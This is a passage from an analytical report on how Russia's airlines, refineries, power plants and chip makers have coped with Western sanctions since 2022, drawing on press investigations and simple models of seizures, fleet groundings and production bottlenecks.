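The Dossier investigation gives a different account of the case. It reports that Protector's owner, facing constant customs delays and the threat of prosecution, sought protection from people linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. They took half of the business, then demanded $100 million to be bought out or to leave the owner alone. According to Dossier, the criminal case followed the owner's refusal. *Russia, il mercato nero che tiene in volo Boeing e Airbus* (Caputo, 2026) also describes links with the security services, but may rely on the same investigation. Whichever account is right, Russia had come to depend heavily on one supplier that it could not easily replace or supervise.

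Counterfeits are harder to document than fraud. Airbus told Yle that it can track genuine parts but that manufacturers cannot police fake ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Russia Secretly Imported €1 Billion in Jet Parts*. None of the customs investigations counted fakes. A forged certificate can look much like a real one, and the usual check is to ask the maker, which a Russian airline can't do.

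### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Western enforcement continued to focus on individual middlemen. In October 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on three of the 12 Indian firms that Matthews and colleagues identified. The European Union had penalised none of them by February 2025, and the European Commission said it had found no concrete evidence of evasion by Indian aviation firms. One Western supplier suspended sales to an Indian customer after the reporters sent it their findings.

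Prosecutions continued in 2026. A Florida jury convicted a Russian citizen living in the state on all 12 counts in a case about aircraft parts for Aeroflot, according to Radio Svoboda's *Гражданин РФ признан виновным в незаконном экспорте авиазапчастей* (2026). In June, Moldova uncovered a scheme to supply Russia with parts for combat aircraft, BlackSeaNews reported. But dozens of companies had exported aircraft parts to Russia in 2025 despite the sanctions, according to a Bloomberg report that BlackSeaNews carried in May.

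Moscow's own police dealt the largest known blow to a supplier in these two years. Meanwhile, Washington relaxed its controls on neighbouring Belarus. In November 2026 the airline Belavia said it had American approval to buy Boeing parts and software directly again, according to Aviation Week's *Belavia Says U.S. Has Cleared It To Resume Boeing Parts Purchases*. If so, Belavia no longer needs middlemen for them.

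### Why enforcement mostly raised prices

An airline with an idle jet will pay far more than the normal price for the missing part. Suppose a pump normally costs $20,000 and the jet earns $10,000 a day after running costs. At five times that price, the airline pays an extra $80,000, which the jet earns back in eight days.

Seizures raise the price further, but they have to be very frequent to stop the trade. If agents seize a share p of shipments and the buyer bears the loss, the average number of shipments the buyer must pay for is

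shipments paid for per part delivered = 1 / (1 − p)

If agents seize one shipment in five, the cost of each shipment that arrives rises by 25 percent. If they seize half, it doubles. They would have to seize four in five to raise it fivefold, an increase some Russian buyers may already be paying. In the Kitty Hawk case, agents had the suspects' names from the beginning but searched fewer than a third of the known shipments.

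Sanctions on middlemen have a similar weakness, because setting up a small trading company takes much less time than investigating one. Yle found that when one company came under sanctions, several new ones quickly replaced it.

Higher prices can still reduce the number of jets an airline keeps flying. If prices triple, an airline with a fixed budget and no other supply can buy only a third as many parts, so g and the number of jets it can sustain both fall by two-thirds. The Russian government has softened this effect by paying for parts itself, though that money has to come from something else.

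Cutting off parts at the source worked better for the F-14 because the US government owned most of the remaining parts and no longer needed them. Doing the same for the Boeing 737 would ground the airlines that still fly it. Even with the F-14, the US government acted only after Iran had spent more than 25 years collecting parts.

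## Russian airliners since 2022: which aircraft stopped first and why

Predictions of collapse have proved premature at Russia's largest airlines. In 2022 experts gave Russian airlines two weeks. In 2025 an aviation safety expert told Radio Free Europe that the year might be the last for most foreign-made aircraft in Russia. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman predicted that the fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year Russian airlines have lost nearly 60*.

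The Russian government made the opposite mistake about wide-body jets, the twin-aisle aircraft that fly the longest routes. In 2022 the transport ministry predicted that Russia's Boeing and Airbus wide-bodies would fall to 52 by 2030. By February 2026, fewer than 60 of the remaining 93 were working, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian airlines face mounting risk after five engine breakdowns*, which cites Kommersant.

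The sanctions helped Russian airlines through the first year by leaving them with spare jets. Before the war the airlines flew more than 800 aircraft, many of them on international routes that closed in 2022. Aboulafia told DW that the airlines could strip the spare jets for parts to keep domestic flights going. Some of the newest jets stopped first because of their engines. Aboulafia had also expected modern jets to suffer most, but because of their software and chips.

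### Why the newest engines failed first

By mid-November 2024, 34 of the 66 A320neo and A321neo jets in Russia were idle, according to Meduza's *Unable to service engines due to sanctions*, which cites Kommersant. The neo ("new engine option") jets are the latest versions of Airbus's main single-aisle airliner. S7 owned 39 of the 66 and had stopped flying 31. Those jets were three to seven years old, an age at which an airliner normally needs little heavy repair.

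The other 27 neos had almost the same airframe, but most had a different engine, the LEAP, made by a French and American joint venture. Only three of the 27 were idle. S7's neos use Pratt & Whitney's PW1000G, a geared turbofan (GTF) in which a gearbox lets the large front fan turn more slowly than the turbine that drives it. This saves fuel, and the gearbox has not been the main problem.

The trouble is in the hot section, where fuel burns and the gas drives the turbine. The gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, which survive only because of internal cooling channels and a heat-resistant coating. Every flight heats and cools these parts, which slowly cracks them. Dust also blocks the channels and wears away the coating. Newer engines save fuel partly by running at higher temperatures and pressures, which leaves less margin for wear. Eventually mechanics have to remove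 the engine and send it to an overhaul shop.

The interval between engine overhauls matters a great deal to an owner under embargo. Suppose one engine needs an overhaul after 12,000 flights and another after 4,000. At four flights a day, the first lasts just over eight years and the second less than three. The second engine only costs more to maintain if the owner has a working overhaul shop, but without one, its jets stop flying more than five years before those with the first engine.

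The discs that hold the blades add a second limit, because they are life-limited parts. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, also disclosed that some discs made between late 2015 and 2021 contained contaminated metal powder and might crack early. Airlines had to remove affected engines for inspection long before the discs reached their normal limits. Judging by their ages, S7's neos date from about 2017 to 2021. Inspecting the discs means taking the engine apart, which requires much the same workshop as an overhaul.

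Russia had no such workshop for the GTF. A transport ministry source told Kommersant that neither S7 Technics nor Iranian firms had managed to repair the engines, according to ch-aviation (2024). The source said Iran works on equipment that is more common and easier to understand. Even airlines outside Russia have trouble finding repairs. IATA has called on manufacturers to give independent workshops fair access to parts, repair information and tools, which suggests many lack that access.

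Airlines everywhere lost GTF jets to these problems, so the embargo can't explain all of S7's groundings. IATA reports that idle GTF jets worldwide peaked at 648 in March 2025, or 28 percent of the fleet. At that rate, 11 of S7's 39 would have been idle without sanctions. The embargo probably accounts for most of the other 20 that were idle in November 2024. It also makes the groundings last longer, since airlines elsewhere get their engines back once a workshop has room to repair them.

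S7's groundings increased over about a year. In October 2023, 5 of its 31 A320neos were idle. By July 2024, 15 were idle, along with all eight A321neos. ch-aviation reports that the airline had expected to cut its winter schedule by 10 to 15 percent. Rosaviatsia's head, Dmitry Yadrov, said the national passenger forecast for 2024 depended on how many neos S7 withdrew.

Kommersant's sources disagreed about why the 31 jets were idle that November. Two said S7 was saving the engines for the next busy season and hoped to bring most of the jets back. Two others said the engines on more than 20 of the jets had reached the end of their lives. The second pair seem to have been right, because 32 neos were idle in June 2026, when demand was high. If S7 still had all 39 neos, seven were still flying, and they needed 14 engines. The 39 had arrived with 78 engines, plus any spares. If mechanics were moving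 good engines to as few jets as possible, roughly a fifth of S7's engines were still usable.

The LEAP engine only delayed the problem for other airlines. By June 2026, all eight A321neos at Ural Airlines, both A320neos at Smartavia and three of Aeroflot's six neos were idle. That brought the number of idle neos outside S7 to 13, up from three nineteen months earlier.

Older engines have lasted better largely because more people can repair them. Thousands of older Airbuses and Boeings use the CFM56, so used parts and experienced mechanics are easier to find, and S7 Technics overhauls the engine itself. S7 is a good test because it flies both old and new types with the same money and access to middlemen. In June 2026, one of its roughly 65 non-neo aircraft was idle, and it was an Embraer.

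### The fleet in June 2026

Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines, or 19.3 percent, were idle on 28 June. It based the count on Flightradar24 and other services and gave drawn-out maintenance as the main cause, according to Економічна правда's *Авіакомпанії РФ тримають на землі 19,3% парку*. People in the industry told the newspaper that up to 10 percent is normal in summer, for planned maintenance. By that standard, at least 63 of the 130 were idle for reasons other than planned maintenance.

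Almost all of the excess idle aircraft were outside the state-controlled Aeroflot group. The group had 37 of its 349 aircraft idle, about 11 percent, which is close to normal. The other eight airlines had 93 of 322 idle, or 29 percent. The airline-by-airline details in BlackSeaNews show that aircraft type mattered as much as ownership. The table uses those details, with S7's neo fleet as of November 2024.

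| Aircraft | Idle | In the fleet | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7's A320neos and A321neos | 32 | 39 | 82% |
| Neos at Ural (A321), Smartavia and Aeroflot (A320) | 13 | 16 | 81% |
| Rossiya's Boeing 747s and 777s | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Nordwind's Airbus A330s and Boeing 777s | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| Superjets at Rossiya, Red Wings and Azimuth | 24 | 117 | 21% |
| Aeroflot's A330s and A350s | 2 | 19 | 11% |
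| S7's other aircraft | 1 | 65 | 2% |
| All aircraft at the 11 airlines | 130 | 673 | 19% |

Among the wide-bodies, the older 747s and 767s were idle more often than the newer A350s, an exception to the pattern of new aircraft failing first. Boeing designed the 747 in the 1960s, yet six of the eight at Rossiya, an Aeroflot subsidiary, were idle, as were all three of Utair's 767s. An airline with three or four jets of one type has few to swap parts with. Airlines may also have been in no hurry to repair them, since Russia had lost many of its long routes. Only one of Aeroflot's seven A350s was idle, although the A350 is about as modern as the A320neo. How long a jet's engines last, who can repair them and how many similar jets the owner has are therefore better guides to whether it will keep flying than its age.

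Azur Air, the largest charter airline, had the worst availability figure. After serious engine problems, Rosaviatsia inspected its fleet and cleared only six of 23 aircraft to fly. Azur's 767s are also an old design, so older engines do not protect an airline indefinitely. The figure partly reflects the regulator's judgment, since more lenient inspectors would have cleared more jets without making them any safer.

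Neos, wide-bodies, Superjets and Azur Air's fleet make up 113 of the 130 idle aircraft. The other 17 came from a group of at least 370, mostly older single-aisle jets, which were still doing most of the flying. Under 5 percent of that group was idle, which is below the normal rate. The airlines may have been postponing heavy overhauls until after the summer, or the count may have missed jets that spent only a few days in a workshop.

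Official figures look better still. Rosaviatsia said in 2025 that 1,088 of the 1,135 aircraft in commercial service, or 96 percent, were airworthy, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The two counts cover different fleets and dates, and they also measure different things, because a jet with a valid certificate can still be parked all summer for lack of usable engines.

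### Safety as a hidden cost

An owner can also keep more aircraft flying by accepting them in worse condition, as the CIA suspected Iran's air force of doing in 1983. Russia has relaxed its rules several times since 2022. It let airlines fly without updated documents from the manufacturers. In 2023 it legalised stripping aircraft for parts, according to The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* (2026).

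Pilots told The Insider, an exiled Russian news outlet, that some of the rules were ignored. Airlines around the world update their navigation databases every 28 days, usually from one of a few Western suppliers. A former pilot called Ivan said that sanctions had left Aeroflot without its German supplier's charts, and that everyone kept flying in violation of the regulations. Russian developers tried to write replacement software, but the results were cumbersome or full of errors. The pilots were anonymous, and there is no public way to check how often this happened. Their account helps explain why losing software support didn't stop the fleet, as Aboulafia had feared it would. Out-of-date data, unlike a worn-out engine, didn't prevent crews from flying.

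Airlines also keep old aircraft in service longer. In 2026 they were taking Tupolevs, Ilyushins, Antonovs and Boeings out of storage because of the shortage, Економічна правда reported. In July 2025 an Antonov An-24, a propeller aircraft almost 50 years old, crashed near Tynda in Russia's Far East and killed all 48 people on board. Investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause. Oleksandr Laneckij, a Lithuania-based aviation consultant, told The Moscow Times that sanctions had contributed, because an aircraft of that age would otherwise probably have been retired. He also said many remote airports cannot handle larger or newer jets, which would have kept the An-24 useful anyway.

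Novaya Gazeta Europe, another exiled outlet, counted more than 800 malfunctions between January and late November 2025, compared with just over 200 in the same months of 2024. Its data came from Aviaincident, a channel that monitors Russian aviation. The two totals may not cover the same events. According to The Moscow Times, the 2025 count includes faults that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings. According to 112.ua's *The number of incidents involving Russian aircraft reached a record in 2024* (2024), the 2024 count included only cases in which the aircraft was officially ready to fly and had passengers on board, and left out faults found before the flight. Airlines cancel many flights because mechanics find a fault before departure. If half of the 2025 cases were of that kind, the comparable number would be about 400, and the rise would be twofold instead of fourfold.

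More flying cannot explain the increase. Kommersant's review of delays in 2025 covered about 865,000 flights, as reported in The Insider's *Long flight delays in Russia doubled in 2025*. If flights had quadrupled since 2024, there would have been about 216,000 that year, when Yadrov expected 98.1 million passengers. Each flight would have had to carry about 450 people, more than twice as many as an A320 can seat. The share of flights with long delays doubled in 2025, but the threat of drone attacks was the main cause of those delays, so they don't show how often aircraft broke down.

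Better reporting probably explains part of the rise. Russia publishes no full register of minor incidents, so outsiders rely on what passengers, airlines and local media reveal. Novaya Gazeta Europe had the same problem in *Flying blind* (2023), which found over 120 incidents in the first eight months of 2023, compared with an average of 55 in the same months of 2018 to 2022. JACDEC, a German company that tracks airline safety, also sees more technical incidents and attributes part of the increase to greater openness. But the head of RANAVIA, a flight safety company, has claimed that airline workers don't report every incident, so the totals may be too low even if better reporting exaggerates the rise.

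JACDEC's figures for larger aircraft show no jump as large as the one in Novaya's. JACDEC has counted an average of 66 minor and serious incidents a year since 2022, and more than 60 in 2025 by October. Jan-Arwed Richter, its chief executive, said that shortages of certified parts might explain the rise since 2022, but not to the point of causing crashes. The number of destroyed aircraft had stayed fairly steady. Deaths averaged about 30 a year over the past decade, compared with 71 a year from 2000 to 2010.

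Russia's transport inspectorate recorded 17 accidents and 37 deaths in 2024, up from 8 accidents and 12 deaths in 2023, according to prm.ua. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence that flying became more dangerous. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, the accident counts for two years would differ at least this much about one time in ten. A single crash can also account for most of a year's deaths, as the Tynda crash did in 2025.

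Technical faults have therefore probably become more common since 2022, though by much less than fourfold in a single year. There is no clear increase in crashes, which may be partly due to the groundings. When an airline parks its worst jets, or a regulator stops 17 aircraft at once, fewer planes are available but passengers are safer. The risk will grow if airlines run so short of jets that they have to keep the worst ones flying.

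### Replacing the jets

Russia's preferred replacement for its Airbuses and Boeings is the MC-21, a single-aisle jet that was supposed to fly with foreign-made engines and parts. Sanctions forced its maker, United Aircraft Corporation, to replace the engines, the composite wing and other components with Russian versions, according to *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026). The Russian components tend to be heavier and more expensive. The project was 21 years old when Vladimir Putin boarded an MC-21 at the Irkutsk factory in July 2026.

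The embargo on parts for existing jets also delayed their successor, the MC-21, which had been designed around the same Western suppliers. Kirill Zhirikhin, who worked on tests of the aircraft at a state research institute until 2022, expects production to be limited. Other insiders think the MC-21 will take too long and cost too much to build to reverse the fleet's decline.

From 2027, the government plans to charge passengers 500 roubles for each domestic flight and 1,000 for each international one to fund the leasing and operation of 258 Russian-built aircraft, according to Euronews' *Russia plans ticket surcharge to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026). If 100 million passengers a year paid at least 500 roubles each, the fee would raise at least 50 billion roubles. At the June 2026 exchange rate, that is about $650 million, or $2.5 million a year for each aircraft. This could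 be a useful subsidy for leases, but it can't quickly give factories the capacity they lack.

Yadrov warned in October 2025 that Russia could lose 339 aircraft within five years in the worst case. The 258 new aircraft would not cover that loss. Only 109 of the 339 were foreign-made and the other 230 were Russian or Soviet types, so Russian airlines would have had many old aircraft to replace even with full Western support.

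Russia has also tried to rent aircraft that their makers still support. In April 2025, Putin allowed Russian airlines to take wet leases from foreign companies, in which the foreign airline supplies the crew and maintenance along with the jet. Russia approached Qatar, Kuwait, Ethiopia and several Central Asian countries, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service. Ethiopia refused that summer, saying that it could not give orders to Ethiopian Airlines and that the airline might face secondary sanctions, which are American penalties on foreign companies that deal with sanctioned ones.

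Russia next asked Vietnam for aircraft. The Russian transport minister, Andrei Nikitin, told reporters on 9 September 2026 that Moscow had sent proposals and the Vietnamese were considering them, RIA Novosti reported. In October, Euronews noted that any aircraft would be an Airbus or Boeing, which exposes the Vietnamese airlines to the same penalties. Nikitin said the aircraft would allow more flights between the two countries, where air traffic had almost tripled in a year. That may be part of the motive, but Russia could add those flights itself if it had enough working jets. As of October, no wet lease with a foreign airline was publicly known.

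### Did the sanctions fail?

The sanctions did not ground Russian aviation within weeks or months. Russian experts described the June 2026 figures as not at all bad for an industry under sanctions, according to BFM.ru's *У российских перевозчиков простаивает 20% от парка самолетов* (2026). Kommersant's sources did not expect a drastic fall in passenger traffic. These experts work in or around the industry and have some reason to reassure the public, but Aeroflot's near-normal figures support their assessment.

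The decline also slowed after the first year. Western jets in operation fell from 544 to 467 by early 2023, a drop of 14 percent. In June 2026 the 11 largest airlines were flying 543 aircraft. Excluding Superjets and S7's Embraers, at most 434 of these were Airbuses and Boeings, about 7 percent fewer than in early 2023. The comparison is rough because the 2026 count leaves out small airlines and may include a few other types. At roughly 2 percent a year, the working fleet would take about 30 years to halve, a slower decline than that of Iran's F-14s.

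Some aircraft fared worse than that average. S7 lost the use of most of its newest jets before they were eight years old, and the wide-body fleet shrank almost to the size the ministry had forecast for 2030, four years early. The remaining fleet is ageing, with few replacements on the way. Boeings and Airbuses still carry 90 percent of passengers. To keep them flying, airlines have bought other companies' jets for parts and paid middlemen several times the normal price.

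The view that sanctions work slowly fits this evidence better, but it cannot be tested without a date, because its supporters can always say that the collapse is still to come. Kommersant's sources expect more aircraft, especially Superjets, to leave service from 2027 as they age and use up their remaining life. The older single-aisle jets will be the best test. If their idle share rises from under 5 percent towards that of the neos, the embargo will have grounded the core of the fleet, only years later than predicted. If it stays within the normal 10 percent, Russia will have shown that a country can run common, well-understood airliners without their makers for as long as it is willing to pay.

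## Russian refineries and power plants: when one failed machine stops the rest

An airline with 22 identical jets loses about 5 percent of its flights when it loses one of them. The jets work in parallel, so the airline's output is the sum of what each one does. The machines in a refinery, a power station or a chip plant mostly work in sequence, and the step with the least capacity limits the whole plant:

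plant output = the smallest value, over all steps, of capacity ÷ visits

Capacity is the number of operations that all the machines at one step can do in an hour. Visits are the number of times each unit of product needs that step.

Suppose a clothing factory has 20 sewing machines and 2 steam presses. Each machine sews 10 seams an hour and a jacket has 10 seams, so the 20 machines can sew 20 jackets an hour. Each press can do 10 jackets an hour, so the presses can also handle 20, and neither step has spare capacity.

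| Machines lost | Machines still working | Jackets per hour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 22 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 sewing machines | 18 of 22 (82%) | 16 | 80% |
| 1 press | 21 of 22 (95%) | 10 | 50% |
| Both presses | 20 of 22 (91%) | 0 | 0% |

Availability is therefore a poor guide to what a plant produces. The factory with one broken press has 95 percent of its machines working but makes half as many jackets. Stripping machines for parts also reduces output more in a plant than in a fleet. A press can't use parts from a sewing machine, so only the other press can supply them, and giving it up halves production.

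Real plants are rarely so finely balanced. If each press could handle 15 jackets an hour, losing one would leave 75 percent of output, and a store of finished jackets would keep the shops supplied during a short repair. Plants with a single machine at each step are the most exposed. If ten such machines each work 95 percent of the time, break down independently and have no storage between them, all ten are running at once only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Ten jets with the same reliability would still make 95 percent of their flights.

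### The broken turbine at NORSI

On 4 January 2024 a turbine broke at NORSI, a refinery near Nizhny Novgorod owned by the oil company Lukoil. NORSI is Russia's fourth-largest refinery and makes about 11 percent of the country's petrol. The failure stopped KK-1, one of the refinery's two catalytic crackers, which turn heavy oil into petrol. The fullest account is a Reuters investigation, which BusinessLIVE published as *Russian oil refineries shudder under sanctions* (2024). None of the investigation's five sources on the incident blamed drones, and Ukrainian drones had not yet hit the refinery.

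Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak said the turbine's blades had failed, while Russia's technical regulator said the broken part belonged to a compressor, according to TASS's *Lukoil to have equipment at refinery up and running in 1-2 months* (2024). Both are right if the turbine drove the compressor, which is a common arrangement.

The cracking process came from UOP, an American engineering firm owned by Honeywell. UOP licensed it to the refinery in 2005 and later won the contract for a second complex, for which it would also supply design, catalysts, equipment, training and technical service (Digital Refining, *Honeywell’s UOP to provide technology for gasoline and petrochemical production to Lukoil*, 2012). UOP withdrew from Russia after the 2022 invasion. The Reuters sources said no other company knew how to repair the unit. Lukoil's engineers looked for spare parts and, according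 to one source, "couldn't find anything".

One source pointed out that refining equipment is much rarer and more specialised than parts for planes or cars, and that Western firms had tightened their checks on sales through third countries. This put Lukoil in a position closer to that of Iran's F-14 squadrons than to Aeroflot's, even though it could presumably have paid a middleman as much as any airline could.

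Three weeks after the breakdown, Sergey Vakulenko, a former head of strategy at the Russian oil company Gazprom Neft, wrote that a repair that might have taken a couple of weeks before the war could now take several months (Vakulenko 2024, *Russia’s Oil Industry Threatened by Ukrainian Drones, Western Sanctions*). Gas compressors are not especially complicated, and Russian and Chinese factories make them, but Lukoil needed parts that fitted the one it had. Russian safety rules also required repairs to follow the original maker's manuals and use original parts. The government had relaxed similar rules for airliners in 2022.

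In late January, Novak said repairs would take at least a month to a month and a half, according to Reuters' *Russia's Novak says NORSI refinery repairs to take at least a month* (2024). At the end of March, he said they needed another month or two. Lukoil restarted KK-1 in June, about five months after the breakdown. That was roughly ten times as long as Vakulenko's pre-war estimate.

It is less clear how Lukoil repaired it. Novak said Russian firms were making the parts but didn't name them. Two of the Reuters sources said Lukoil had also asked Chinese companies for help. One thought the Chinese had the technology, but that using it would often mean replacing a whole unit at great cost. The refinery's second cracking complex took five years to build and cost $1 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Lukoil starts up cracker at Russian refinery* (2015). KK-1 was running again within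 three months of Novak's March statement, so Lukoil almost certainly repaired the old unit, most likely with copied blades.

### What the refinery lost

Two Reuters sources said that NORSI cut its petrol output by 40 percent. At a normal output of 405,000 tonnes a month and a price of $587 a tonne, that is about $95 million a month in lost sales. The cracker, KK-1, probably accounts for only part of this. Reuters' *Russia's Lukoil has shut catalytic cracker at its NORSI refinery, sources say* later put its share of the plant's petrol at about 25 percent, which would be worth about $60 million a month. Reuters' *Russia's NORSI refinery may halve high-octane gasoline output after outages* (2024) reported that a second petrol-making unit, a reformer, had also gone out of service on 7 January. Drones later damaged other equipment.

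Lukoil also lost less than the value of its lost sales, because a refinery that can't crack its heavy oil can still sell that oil at a lower price. Vakulenko notes that Russia earns relatively little extra by exporting fuel instead of crude oil.

The losses were smaller than the jacket factory's because a refinery's production line branches. Primary distillation units first separate crude oil into lighter and heavier parts, and several later units then make ingredients for petrol. Losing one cracker cuts off only some of those ingredients. In February, with KK-1 idle, NORSI still processed about 42,250 tonnes of crude a day, within a few percent of its usual rate, so the breakdown was not apparent from its crude intake.

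Russia's refineries also work in parallel. A 40 percent cut at NORSI removed about 4 percent of the country's petrol. The Energy Ministry covered the shortfall by reducing exports and redirecting fuel from other companies, according to Interfax's *Russia's gasoline production falls owing to accident at Lukoil's Nizhny Novgorod refinery* (2024). The nearly two million tonnes in storage could replace NORSI's lost petrol for about a year if nothing else broke. The government still banned petrol exports for six months, partly because other refineries also had problems. NewsBase lists the NORSI breakdown and the drone strikes among the causes of the tight supply.

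KK-1 broke down again on 13 November 2024, five months after its restart. The other cracker, KK-2, had been out for planned maintenance since the end of September and came back only after 19 November, so NORSI seems to have had no working cracker for about six days. KK-1 was running again by 22 November, but below its normal capacity, according to Reuters' *Russia's Lukoil restoring cracker at NORSI refinery, gasoline output rising, sources say*.

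The refinery called reports of a shutdown fake and said both crackers were working within its planned programme. That could also describe a cracker shut for planned maintenance, so the denial is weak evidence against sources who cited the plant's own operating data. Those sources did not give a cause. Imperfect copies of parts would be expected to lead to a second failure this soon, but the fault may have been in a different part.

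### Separating out the drones

A drone attack in March 2024 caused a fire and stopped a different NORSI unit, CDU-6, the refinery's largest primary distillation unit. NORSI's crude intake fell from 42,250 tonnes a day to about 22,000. Lukoil restarted CDU-6 on 22 June, 102 days after the attack, at about 60 percent of its capacity, according to Reuters' *Russia's No.4 oil refinery restarts key unit damaged by drone, sources say*. KK-1 was out of service for longer because of a few broken turbine blades.

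The two repairs overlapped, which makes the effect of the embargo harder to measure. The cracker, KK-1, gets its oil from CDU-6, and Reuters reported at the end of May that this supply would resume once CDU-6 was back (*Lukoil expects to restart damaged NORSI oil refinery units in June*, 2024). If the new blades were ready before then, the drone attack caused the last part of KK-1's outage and the missing parts caused the rest.

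Ukraine has since begun targeting equipment that is hard to replace. *Running on empty* (Voloshin, 2026), an analysis for The Insider, reports that Ukrainian planners told the Financial Times they now aim at primary units, catalyst units and compressors. They also hit repaired units again before production recovers. Vakulenko warned in 2024 that small drones can't destroy a refinery but can disable a compressor or a control unit.

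S&P Global counted at least 26 Russian refineries knocked out by strikes between January and July 2026, and seven of these had not restarted by late August. In August, the Orsk refinery stopped completely after a strike damaged critical equipment that was apparently imported, and repairs could take up to six months. NORSI had halted in April after another attack, Reuters reported in *Russia's Major NORSI Oil Refinery Halted Operations After Sunday Drone Attack* (2026).

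It is hard to tell from these figures what the embargo would have done by itself. Russian firms got 19 of the 26 refineries running again, at least in part, without the Western companies that had equipped many of them. Voloshin thinks repairs are falling behind and that the industry's dependence on sanctioned parts makes this worse. But a refinery that drones hit every few weeks would struggle even with UOP's engineers on site. The first five months of KK-1's troubles are better evidence of the embargo's effect, because they began with an ordinary mechanical fault.

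### Gas turbines without Siemens

Power stations feed the grid in parallel, but the machines inside them depend on one another. In a combined-cycle station, a gas turbine drives a generator, and its hot exhaust boils water for a steam turbine. If the gas turbine fails, the steam turbine loses its heat and stops too, though the gas turbine can often keep running when the steam turbine fails.

Russia bought many of its gas turbines from Siemens and other Western makers, and Siemens left the country after the invasion. In October 2026 the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said Russia could no longer import these turbines or spare parts for them. According to Vesti's *В России осваивают полный цикл производства и ремонта импортных турбин* (2026), repair firms had therefore moved from simple work to making parts themselves, by analysing the materials and reverse engineering the originals. Alikhanov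 said domestic firms already make every part of Russian-designed turbines, including the blades and combustion chambers. The hardest foreign parts to copy are probably those in the hot section, as with S7's grounded jets.

Alikhanov said Russian firms had mastered almost the whole range of foreign turbines and would deal with the few exceptions in the coming years. He didn't identify the exceptions, though any one of them could keep a turbine idle. His ministry oversees the programme and had recently overstated Russia's self-sufficiency in aircraft parts.

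Some owners have taken on the work themselves. Prime's *В "Газпроме" заявили о готовности поставлять газотурбинные двигатели* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Gazprom Energoholding, which owns power stations, offered other companies a gas turbine engine it had produced with its own resources. In November the cement maker Cemros announced in *Отечественные решения для импортного оборудования* (2026), a press release carried by Vedomosti, that it had finished testing Russian parts for a Siemens SGT-400, a small industrial turbine. The announcement came more than four years after the invasion, which suggests that for some models the copying has only just reached the testing stage.

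The alternative is to replace the foreign turbine with a Russian one. The first mass-produced GTD-110M, a large Russian gas turbine, had run for 12,000 hours by June 2026, according to Сухоруков's *Первая серийная турбина большой мощности ГТД-110М наработала 12 тыс. часов*. That is about sixteen months of continuous running, which is a respectable start but short for a machine that operators expect to keep for decades. In October the manufacturer Power Machines said it had tested an updated version of its own large turbine and was preparing to ship it, according to Prime's *Силовые машины" испытали и готовят к отгрузке турбину ГТЭ-170.2* (2026).

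Power Machines was late with 30 of the 36 turbines it had under contract, Energy Ministry official Andrei Maksimov said on 30 November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Минэнерго сообщило о задержке поставок 30 турбин «Силовыми машинами»* (2026). Prime's *"Силмаш" задерживает сроки поставки 30 газотурбин из 36 законтрактованных* (2026) describes all 36 as gas turbines. Kommersant calls them only turbines and reports that deliveries of steam turbines had run up to two years late, so the total may include both kinds. The difference matters for owners of Siemens machines. Alikhanov expects Russia to build 12 gas turbines a year from 2029, and at that rate 30 would take two and a half years.

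In September Alikhanov had said that deliveries were generally on schedule, but officials had revised that schedule in 2025. He blamed the earlier delays on sanctions against Russian manufacturers. If he is right, the embargo has slowed the replacements as well as the repairs, just as it delayed the MC-21 airliner.

The best-documented effect so far is the loss of modernisation projects. Maksimov said generating companies gave up projects with a total capacity of 2 gigawatts because the steam turbines were late. That is less than 1 percent of Russia's generating capacity, and the stations can presumably keep running their old equipment, which will need more fuel and repairs than the new turbines would have.

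## Russian and Belarusian chip plants under sanctions

Russia's main chip plants have kept working without Western suppliers since 2022, although they ought to be more fragile than the NORSI refinery because every wafer has to pass through hundreds of steps in sequence. They make old kinds of chip on old machines, which is an advantage under an embargo.

The best-known plant is Mikron in Zelenograd, a district of Moscow that was the centre of the Soviet chip industry. According to Denis Shamiryan, a lithography specialist cited by The Insider, Mikron mass-produces chips at the 180 nm node but makes 90 nm chips only in small lots. Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* gives Mikron's range as 180 to 90 nm without that distinction. Mikron's chips go into bank cards, passports, transport cards and internet equipment.

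Mikron reached 90 nm with the help of the French-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics. The Insider says the lithography equipment for this process also came from STMicroelectronics. The company doesn't make lithography machines, so it presumably passed on scanners that another firm had built.

Sanctions reached Zelenograd in stages. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Mikron lost its partner's help with the next node. *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023) reports that American restrictions in 2016 made servicing much harder at Angstrem, a neighbouring chipmaker. In 2022 the European Union blocked sales of chipmaking machines and their parts, and the US Treasury sanctioned Mikron. Some of these plants therefore had six years to find other suppliers and mechanics before the main embargo began.

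### The 65 nm plan

Mikron agreed with STMicroelectronics in 2011 to start making 65 nm chips. The partners suspended this work in 2014, and the Russian government later told Mikron to begin mass production by 2028. Intel, AMD and IBM started in 2006 and 2007, so Mikron would be about 21 years behind them even if it met the deadline.

With at most two years left, there is little public sign of a 65 nm line at Mikron. Its borrowing doesn't suggest a large expansion either. CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026) reports that the company pledged buildings and equipment against loans of 11.6 billion roubles, made a loss in 2025 and paid no dividend. Only 243 million roubles of those loans, about 2 percent, were for an investment project, and the rest refinanced older debts. The state could still pay for a new line another way.

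Other projects have stalled. A 65 nm plant planned for Tatarstan, codenamed Volga, needed tens of billions of roubles that nobody provided, according to www1.ru's *New 65nm chip factory almost appeared in Russia* (2025). A newer plan, described in Dexter's *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (2026), is for a plant that would start at 55 to 40 nm and reach 28 nm five years later, or in 2033 if it opened in 2028. Notebookcheck had earlier reported that Russia hoped to make 28 nm chips by the end of the decade.

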